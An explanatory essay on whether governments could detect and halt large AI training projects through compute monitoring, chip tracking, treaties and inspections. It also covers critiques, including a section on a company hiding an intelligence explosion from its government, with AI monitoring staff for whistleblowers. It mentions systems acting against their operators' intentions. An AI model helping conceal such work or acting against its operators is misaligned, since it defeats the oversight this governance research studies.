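# Whether large AI projects can be seen and stopped before they cause harm

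## What a large AI project consists of and what an outsider could notice

The most capable AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, take an enormous amount of computation to build. Companies do this computation on specialized chips that fill buildings the size of factories, and the largest of these sites use as much electricity as a city. Some researchers and officials find this reassuring. They reason that if nobody can build such a system without a site like this, nobody can build a dangerous one in secret, and governments could watch the few projects big enough to matter and halt one before it did harm. "Dangerous" here means that a system could contribute to harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting against the intentions of the people who run it.

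Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously." Sceptics reply that dangerous systems will get small enough to hide, that nobody can see from outside a building what its computers are doing, or that governments would know and still not act in time.

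### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the program that uses them. Training sets the numbers. The computer feeds the model some data (mostly text), compares the model's prediction with what came next, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. A single arithmetic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training runs are usually measured by their total FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros) to train, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

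Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. One training run needs far more compute (computing work, or the hardware that does it) than producing one answer. But a popular product gives a great many answers, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already took most of the world's AI compute. The same chips can do both training and inference.

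The best-known AI chip is Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has since released faster chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Eight H100s go into a server that weighs 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. The standard layout in Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* puts four of these servers in a rack, and fast network links join the racks into a cluster. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s in a cluster of 24,000, housed in a single data center building.

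The links matter because the chips work almost in lockstep. Each chip holds part of the model or processes part of the data, and the chips must exchange results after every training step. A delay anywhere leaves expensive chips idle. Nvidia's design for H100 clusters limits InfiniBand cables, which carry this traffic, to 50 meters. Developers have therefore had a strong reason to place the chips close together, which concentrates the electricity use and the heat.

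A data center is the building, or group of buildings, that supplies the chips with power and removes the heat. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most detailed public records of these sites, counts neighboring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 kilometers apart.

### From a training run to chips and megawatts

A simple formula connects the size of a training run to the hardware behind it:

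training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it is double the speed available in most uses, so the usual peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. No real run reaches the peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for one another. Meta achieved 38 to 43% of peak speed on Llama 3, so 40% is a fair assumption for a well-run project.

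A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so one H100 contributes 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing the size of the run by that figure gives the number of chips. An eight-chip server's 10.2 kilowatts comes to nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and a modest allowance for cooling raises that to 1.4. The last column below uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, chips included.

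| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Racks | Power | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 90 | 4 MW | $120 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 900 | 40 MW | $1.2 billion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 9,000 | 400 MW | $12 billion |

(Lawmakers have picked thresholds in the same range. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.)

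How far can one trust these numbers? Probably to within a factor of two or three, because the inputs pull in different directions:

- The share of peak varies a lot. The team behind *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reached 56% on a small run with 128 H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21% for steady running and 18% once restarts count. But that run used Nvidia's B300, whose peak is 2,250 trillion operations per second, so even at 18% each chip did about as much useful work as an H100 at 40%.
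- Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is twice as fast. If the share of peak held up, that would halve the number of chips.
- The allowance of 1.4 kilowatts is lean. Nvidia's plan for a 1,016-chip installation comes to about that much at peak before any cooling, once switches and storage count. Epoch AI's usual overheads of 20 to 40% would raise it to between 1.7 and 2 kilowatts. Newer chips, on the other hand, do more work per watt.

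A builder could also take longer than a hundred days. Spread over a year, the 10²⁵ run would need only about 800 H100s and little more than one megawatt. Commercial developers are in a race and would hardly consider waiting that long, but someone whose main concern was staying hidden might.

The table also covers only one successful training run. Developers first test many ideas on smaller runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites the organization's earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than the final runs. A project that has to discover its own methods will therefore need considerably more than the table shows, though copying a published recipe could greatly reduce that need.

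### The largest projects at the end of 2026

Epoch AI measures the largest data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a site's total computing speed. The largest in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, at about 1.11 million. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second at 1.02 million, and a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic is third at 818,000. New Carlisle has the largest power capacity, with 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

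On the same assumptions as the table, Colossus 2 would finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six hours if the whole site worked on it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take two and a half days, and one of 10²⁷ less than four weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run publicly known by mid-2026, for SpaceXAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the whole site about 13 days. In practice a site this size does many things at once, and SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor.

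Large AI projects also cost billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the capital cost of the site at $35.8 billion so far, rising to $58 billion with the expansion planned for early 2027. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

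Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should need about 2,263 megawatts when it is complete in 2028.

Most sites outside the United States are smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese data center in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power and a cost of $6.4 billion. It has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, but it could still complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about five weeks if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

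The leading companies' whole AI operations are as big as cities, but not every training run that someone might want to stop is necessarily that big. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs about a quarter of one percent of Colossus 2 for a hundred days. How far the size of the biggest data centers should reassure us therefore depends on how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous.

### The traces a project leaves

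Colossus 2 shows how much an outsider can learn when a company builds at full speed and makes little effort to hide it. Epoch AI's record of the site starts with land being cleared next to an existing building on February 28, 2025. By September the site had 121 cooling units, enough for about 200 megawatts, and gas turbines stood just across the state line in Mississippi. The first group of about 110,000 processors came online in October, less than eight months after the clearing. Epoch AI worked this out from satellite images of the cooling and power equipment, and SpaceX later reported matching numbers in a filing with the US securities regulator.

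Other large projects leave traces of the same kinds:

- Chip orders. One company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains, so an order for tens of thousands passes through few hands.
- Construction. Satellites can pick up cleared land, new roofs and finished buildings, and repeated images date each stage.
- Power supply. A big site needs a substation next to it, or its own gas turbines, or both. A utility has to plan for the load.
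- Heat. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and at the newest sites long rows of fans outside the buildings or on their roofs carry it away. An analyst can count the fans and estimate the power of the computers inside.
- Permits. In the United States the backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit. The applications often include blueprints and the owner's name.
- Financing. Few organizations can pay for a billion-dollar building without lenders or shareholders, who want to know what they are paying for.
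- Hiring, and staff who talk. A project needs researchers, electricians and technicians, and it needs some of them around the clock. By the figure in *TrainMover* (2024), the 16,000-chip Llama 3 job ran for 2.7 hours on average between failures. Any of these people may speak to a journalist, a regulator or a friend at another company. Their bosses talk as well: Musk has posted details of both Colossus sites on social media.

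Most of these traces become harder to notice as the project gets smaller. A 400-megawatt site needs new power lines and a lot of new outdoor equipment. A project with ninety racks drawing 4 megawatts could fit in an existing data center, where a neighbor might notice only a few delivery trucks. At that size, the main remaining traces are the chip order and the people involved.

Traces can also point to the wrong party. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The permit, the substation and the chip order then belong to the cloud company, and its link to the AI developer is a contract that may well be secret. The same data center may also serve hundreds of customers who have nothing to do with advanced AI.

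Satellite images of a data center's buildings and cooling equipment don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions (inference). There are some clues, such as the constant internet traffic that inference needs and training mostly doesn't, but detecting them requires access to the network or to the operator's records.

### Four claims that must all hold

The hope that large AI projects can be seen and stopped thus bundles together several different claims:

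1. A dangerous system needs a large amount of compute.
2. Someone outside the project notices compute on that scale.
3. An observer who has noticed it can tell what it is being used for.
4. Someone then has the time, the authority and the will to stop it.

The sections below give the arguments for and against the hope that large AI projects can be seen and stopped before they cause harm, then test the four claims it depends on one by one. All four have to be true. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give all four together only about a 41% chance. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Perfect satellite coverage doesn't help if a project fits in an office basement, or if every government can see the project but none will stop it.

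The table above connects the first two claims. If danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, observers are looking for a site that uses roughly 400 megawatts, and there are few of those. If it begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, the site would use only 4 megawatts, as a great many buildings do.

Whether the fourth claim holds depends on whether one considers the time it takes to build a site or the time it takes to train a model. Colossus 2 was under construction for most of a year before its first chips ran, which is ample warning that someone will have a lot of compute. But once such a site is running, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could be finished in about three days.

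## The case that large AI projects can be seen and stopped

The question of whether governments would notice a dangerous AI project predates the giant data centers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a government would probably try to take over any project it knew was close to building a machine much smarter than humans. Finding out about such a project would be harder, because AI research at the time seemed to need little more than a personal computer.

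As training runs grew to fill whole buildings, compute began to look like something a government could monitor. Tim Hwang was among the first to write about this, in 2018. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments might enforce rules on training. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) The plan is meant to work even against a company or country that would cheat if it could avoid detection. Every AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it held in memory, and the chip's owner would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would check the fingerprints from a random sample of chips against those records. The countries that make chips would account for every new one, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

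Shavit left the choice of rules open. Governments could use the scheme to require reports of large training runs, to make developers seek approval, or to ban some runs outright. The scheme depends most on claim 1 above, that a dangerous system needs a large amount of compute. Shavit accepts that the scheme is useful only as long as the most dangerous models come from large-scale training, and AI researchers disagree about how long that will be.

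### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in 2024. They start from a practical question: which of the things that go into an AI system could a government get hold of? They rated compute, data, algorithms and skilled people on four properties, along with the finished model:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
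| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are about how easily a government could control each thing, not about how much it contributes to AI.

Compute is detectable because its bulk leaves the traces described earlier. Sastry and colleagues caution that someone could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

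Chips are what economists call excludable, meaning their owner can keep other people from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. They also have limited capacity, so computing time that one customer uses is not available to another. But anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips. Each type of chip has a known speed and memory, so the count gives a fair idea of what the chips' owner could train. A law can therefore set a numerical limit on compute. It would be much harder to write a law about talent, because measures of it, such as citation counts, are crude and favor older researchers.

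The last property is that compute has few suppliers. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data center graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, which print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so no one can build a rival supply chain quickly. A government can therefore start tracking AI chips at a handful of factories, if the countries that host them cooperate.

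Sastry and colleagues think governments could use this control over compute to see who is building what, steer resources toward beneficial projects, and enforce rules. Their suggestions include an international registry of chips and a system that requires the consent of several parties before a risky training run can start. The 19 authors disagree about which of these policies would be a good idea.

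They also claim less than some of the people who cite them. They expect better chips and algorithms to bring any given ability within reach of smaller and smaller projects. Control of compute may then delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it, and society would have to use the delay to prepare its defenses.

### The comparison with uranium

Governments have controlled a dangerous technology through its physical ingredients before. Nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs both use enriched uranium, and as Shavit points out, the same centrifuges can produce the fuel for either, depending on how long they run and how the operator arranges them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 let countries have nuclear power while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked that they were not making bombs. More than fifty years later, only nine countries have nuclear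 weapons.

Sastry and colleagues compare the way chip factories and data centers turn raw materials into a model that may be harmless or dangerous to the way miners and enrichment plants turn ore into material for a reactor or a weapon. Both processes are slow, expensive and difficult, and both pass through stages where an inspector can keep accounts. AI chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the specialized goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

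Those who compare AI chips to uranium acknowledge that the comparison fails in several places. Uranium is radioactive, which helps customs officers find it at a border and inspectors check what a plant has been doing, but chips emit no similar signal. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing, and it can process almost anything. Enriched uranium has few uses, so its owner's intentions are easier to guess.

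The most serious difference from nuclear weapons is that somebody can copy a finished model. A weapon design is of little use without uranium, but a model's weights are the product itself. Anyone who downloads them can skip the training, along with the data center, the chip order and everything else an inspector might have noticed. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls have to be in place before dangerous weights become public. They admit that nuclear controls developed differently, over decades and in response to crises.

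### The argument, step by step

Put together, the reasoning runs as follows, with each premise corresponding to one of the four claims above:

1. The most dangerous AI systems will come from very large training runs, which need thousands of AI chips.
2. A few companies make those chips, and large numbers of them need conspicuous buildings. Governments that keep records from the factory onward can know where nearly all of them are.
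3. With access to a known site, inspectors can find out whether its chips are doing forbidden work.
4. Governments can cut off a project's chips, power or premises, and if they fear the result enough they will do so in time.

Conclusion: governments that set out to do it can find a dangerous AI project and halt it before it does harm.

The four properties of compute support some of these premises much better than others. The fact that chips are detectable, countable and made by few firms is good evidence for premise 2. Excludability shows that governments could cut a project off, which is half of premise 4, but no property of a chip can show that they will want to. The properties also give little support to premise 3, since two data centers can have identical chips and run different programs. The more ambitious proposals therefore consist largely of inspections, treaties and penalties.

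### A treaty against large training runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. MIRI's governance team has drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

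The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a five-hundredth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, and as of mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first look at the code and the data. The coalition could not recall models that companies had released, so it would forbid anyone to train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

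On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290 H100s for a hundred days. They would fill nine racks and draw less than half a megawatt, far too little to show up in a satellite picture. The draft would therefore require governments to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it under monitoring within 120 days, rather than rely on spotting buildings. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a group of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level, even if it ran efficiently with fast 8-bit arithmetic.

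Several parties would do the watching:

- A new technical body would keep a register of chips, follow each new one from the factory to a declared site, and coordinate permanent checks on what the chips are doing. If it couldn't verify a site, the chips there would have to be switched off.
- The United States and China would each run their own verification as well, using their intelligence agencies, and would receive everything the technical body learned.
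- Employees could report violations. Member countries would have to protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum.

The drafters would also restrict research, which they concede is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, and 16 unmonitored H100s could do that in four weeks. So the treaty would ban work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, in effect to keep premise 1 true. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked.

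A country that broke the rules would face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or destroy its hardware, and the other members would agree in advance not to retaliate.

This design is weakest if the United States or China cheats. They are the only initial members of the executive council, which decides by consensus. The council must approve any surprise inspection, so either country could block inspections of its own sites. The council also needs consensus to find that anyone has broken the treaty. But a member may take forcible action on its own, and the council reviews it only afterward. Enforcement between the two strongest members therefore depends on what each is prepared to do alone.

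In day-to-day operation, the treaty depends most on premise 2, because it requires finding very small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues expect this to be "challenging". They also hold the treaty to a stricter standard than the nuclear treaties have met. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think that even one such failure with superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

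### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants the United States and China to restrain AI together, but it would let training continue. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a story in which the two countries make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this "Plan A" but does not forecast that anyone will adopt it.

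Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, describes its controls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check that they did. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers, where each side could audit the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips and leave 1.5% hidden.

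Both countries would then pause new training while they negotiated. When training resumed, companies in many countries could train models at the audited sites, under a limit on capability that the two governments would raise together. Developers would have to reveal their research methods to everyone, so that a rival or a regulator could object to anything dangerous. The proposal advises against publishing the weights of the best models, because a secret project could use them.

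Plan A lets training continue, which makes the inspectors' job much harder. They have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, whereas inspectors under the MIRI treaty mostly need to tell the training of new models from the use of old ones. Plan A therefore depends most on premise 3. Alexander says the necessary monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet but could be ready in one to two years.

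Plan A's answer to a serious violation is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put its new data centers within its rival's reach, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's account of a breakdown, in which the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites and China would destroy its own chips before they got there. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, describes a technical version in which American chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. This arrangement is meant to secure premise 4 in advance. If it worked, a government that caught its rival cheating could shut down most of the rival's compute by stopping the messages, which is a much smaller decision than bombing a data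 center.

The authors don't expect the deal to last. Alexander cites the New START nuclear weapons treaty, which expired in 2026, as an example of how such agreements end. Hidden projects would also make progress in the meantime, and better technology would eventually let people train dangerous systems on modest hardware. The authors therefore plan for companies to use the time to build AI systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans, keep them under guard, and set them to work on making superintelligence safe. The plan fits the view of Sastry and colleagues that controlling compute mainly gains time.

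### Whether rivals could check on each other

Plan A and the MIRI treaty both assume that two countries that distrust each other can inspect each other's data centers without revealing their own secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a detailed study of that assumption by a group at Oxford, examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It concludes that states could verify many of these agreements without speculative advances.

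Harack and colleagues think verification of AI in data centers is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In one of their schemes, states would install special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers they want to check. They would also set up a shared data center, which both sides had inspected and trusted, to analyze sensitive information without revealing it to either. The researchers are much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices, particularly weapons, because they expect governments to resist detailed inspection of those devices.

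Their work depends on premise 3 more than on any other. They ask whether states could find out that a rival was breaking an agreement, but leave open how the other states would respond.

### Why governments might agree

These proposals can't go ahead unless governments want them. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They think that would change if leaders came to believe that superintelligence carried even a 10% risk of human extinction, because governments don't knowingly accept so large a risk in any other area. They also think the United States would achieve little by pausing alone, because a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Other countries would have a more ordinary reason to join an agreement, since only members could buy AI chips.

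The AI Futures Project argues that if China is behind in the race, an enforced tie is better for its leaders than losing. They may also share the worry that AI is changing society too fast. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the scenario assumes the United States will make wise choices and aims for realism only in how everyone else behaves.

That assumption looks optimistic at the moment. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged in September that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the two presidents might have an opportunity to cooperate on its most dangerous risks.

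## The case that seeing them will not be enough

Critics give four main reasons to doubt that monitoring large AI projects would prevent a disaster, even if governments agreed to do it. Compute may be a poor sign of danger. A company might make its decisive advance in secret, inside a known data center. Leaders might see clear evidence and explain it away. And the monitoring could do serious harm of its own.

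### Compute as a poor and fading sign of danger

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Lawmakers who set one use the size of a training run as a stand-in for risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that it is a bad stand-in and complains that neither the US executive order of 2023 (10²⁶ FLOP) nor the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) explained its number.

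Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep beating big ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters score below the best small model at the time. Better data and training methods explain much of this. Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody knows where to set a threshold.

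These comparisons show a bit less than they seem to. Training compute depends on both a model's number of parameters and how much text it processes, so a small model trained for a long time can use as much compute as a big one trained briefly. Aya 23 is also newer than BLOOM, so comparing them gives good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that compute is useless for comparing two models from the same year. Hooker's proposal still uses compute. The threshold would move each year with the models released, and regulators would combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

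How serious Hooker's objection is depends largely on the danger. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, while the compute needed for the world's most capable model keeps rising. If the danger is a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, small projects will eventually reach it, and the objection is very serious. If the danger comes from the most capable system, a threshold that rises with the compute used by the leading projects could still cover the few that matter.

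Inference creates a separate problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from the finding that a model often performs better if it can spend more compute on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer. Ten times as much inference often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

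effective size = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, because each tenfold increase in inference adds 0.7 to the exponent (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training run would still be below both the American and the European thresholds. Developers can also spread inference over many sites much more easily than training, so watching the largest data centers would reveal less.

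Ord acknowledges that many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a point, and that getting past these plateaus takes skilled research. Generating millions of answers at 10,000 times the normal cost also still requires a great many chips, though getting a single answer to a dangerous question may not. Ord was writing amid reports that pre-training had stalled at about the scale of GPT-4, which took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Total training compute has kept growing since then, and the estimate for Grok 4 is about 25 times the GPT-4 figure.

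Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments can contain the knowledge needed to build AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) notes that many organizations already publish their complete code, data and training methods. It argues that as training gets cheaper, surveillance of data centers becomes less practical, and governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep it effective. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), gives examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to find security flaws in hospital software.

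The follow-up essay also estimates that freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions can provide only a few months' delay. But that estimate reflects current conditions, in which companies may train large models and give them away. It is weak evidence of how large the gap would be if governments controlled the chips those companies use. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a catastrophe caused by an AI with its own goals highly speculative. They grant that if one expects superintelligence, restricting who can build powerful AI might be necessary.

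Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the thresholds are crude. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for them because tests of dangerous abilities can't detect failures that nobody has thought to test for, and urges regulators to revise the numbers quickly. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls thresholds one tool among many. But a fixed threshold catches more models every year, even when used only as a first filter. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the emerging view is that thresholds can identify models for closer examination but need to be combined with rules on inference.

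Researchers could test much of this objection. They could record the smallest training run that produces each dangerous ability and track how quickly that minimum falls. If models trained with a hundredth of the compute regularly matched the previous year's leaders at hacking or virology, Hooker would be right about those dangers. Researchers should count small models trained on a large model's answers separately, because those require the large model to exist first. They could test Ord's argument by giving a small model 10,000 times the usual inference compute and seeing whether it catches up with a large model or levels off.

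### A secret advance inside a known data center

Even if a dangerous AI system needs an enormous data center, the first such system might appear in one that analysts already know about. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 blog post, considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems, and within months they might surpass humans in every important field. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. According to the post, a company could go through one without telling the public or most of its own government.

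A company might want secrecy for several reasons. Its rivals could speed up if they knew, foreign spies could try to steal the system, and its own government could shut the project down or seize it. The post lists five objections to the idea that secrecy would work, and its author has answers to most of them:

- Customers. The company might need feedback from millions of users to train its best models. The author expects it to go on selling weaker models while keeping the best for its own research.
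- Spies. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway, which would give the company's government less reason to want secrecy. The post has no direct answer to this.
- Leaks. A project this large would normally involve hundreds of people. But if AI does the research, a very small team could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't go home, and whose memories the company can erase. AI could also monitor the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing.
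- Hardware. Nobody can hide the data centers. But the company would build most of them beforehand, and those that serve customers look very similar to those that run AI researchers.
- Money. Investors like to see users and revenue. The author guesses at a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion, and notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025.

Outsiders might not believe an employee who did speak out. They have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that "our model is massively speeding up research" would sound like another one. A commenter suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model at work or internal papers. This suggestion made the author somewhat more hopeful about whistleblowers.

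Ord's description of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, helps explain how research could look like ordinary use. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program ran it thousands of times to find better ones. The developers trained the network to predict those better moves directly, then repeated the process, with two copies of the system playing 25,000 games against each other in each round. A company could similarly use a lot of inference to find excellent answers with a language model, then train the model to produce them right away. Much of the compute would go into running the model, so an inspector who looked only for training could miss a large part of the project.

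The author calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible", which seems fair, since the argument rests mostly on speculation about how companies would behave. One commenter expected AI to improve gradually, and thought that if only one or two firms were capable of such a breakthrough, governments could watch them closely. That sounds right if governments have access to the firms' internal records, but it doesn't help much if they have only satellite images.

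The AI Futures Project's Plan A does provide for such access. A defender of the plan, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the debate, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that all AI research on legal chips would be regulated and open to view. Secret researchers would also struggle to use the best legal AI systems, because monitors would check what people asked those systems to do. This is a good answer to the secrecy problem, but it requires monitoring inference as well as training.

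Outsiders could look for a company whose computing capacity far exceeds what its public products need. To judge that, they would have to know how heavily customers use those products and how much compute each answer takes, which companies rarely disclose. They could also look at the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones. The secrecy argument would look much weaker if journalists or regulators kept learning of major internal advances within days.

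### Evidence that leaders explain away

Monitoring produces evidence, but someone has to decide what it means. An inspector who finds 3,000 chips missing from a register may have discovered a secret project or a clerical error. The people deciding may have strong reasons to prefer the harmless explanation, especially if the other one would mean confronting a rival power or closing a profitable company.

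*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a 2026 critique of Plan A, argues that the plan has elaborate arrangements for seeing what everyone is doing but almost none for deciding what to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress toward an AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents bargain, trade threats and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic doubts that either country would make its economy so vulnerable to the other without a better way to settle disputes.

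Nuclear deterrence has an advantage here because radar can detect missiles in the air. The critic asks us to imagine that the only warning of a nuclear attack came from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing with one another. A rival would know that a leader who received such a warning would hesitate.

The comparison is fair for a question like whether a new training method is safe. It is less fair for the simpler rules, because whether an unregistered cluster of chips exists is a matter of fact. The MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave officials less room to argue than Plan A's limit on capability. But Hooker's objection that such a number may be a poor guide to danger applies to any treaty that relies on one. A limit on capability is better aimed at the danger, but the parties can dispute it indefinitely, so negotiators have to choose which problem to accept.

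Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring equipment can show that a country broke a rule, but can't give the other country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and leaders change. Even a supposedly "trustless" system requires each side to trust the original chip declarations, the inspectors and the standards of evidence. Friedman also cites the plan's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

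Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to the critique for the AI Futures Project, said that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks openness about research, plus the threat that countries would destroy each other's compute, would still be a big improvement on the present, even if countries had to muddle through each dispute. The scenario also includes failures of judgment. Mowshowitz notes that in one of its alternative endings, officials approve a flawed safety case, which is a developer's argument that its system is safe enough to use.

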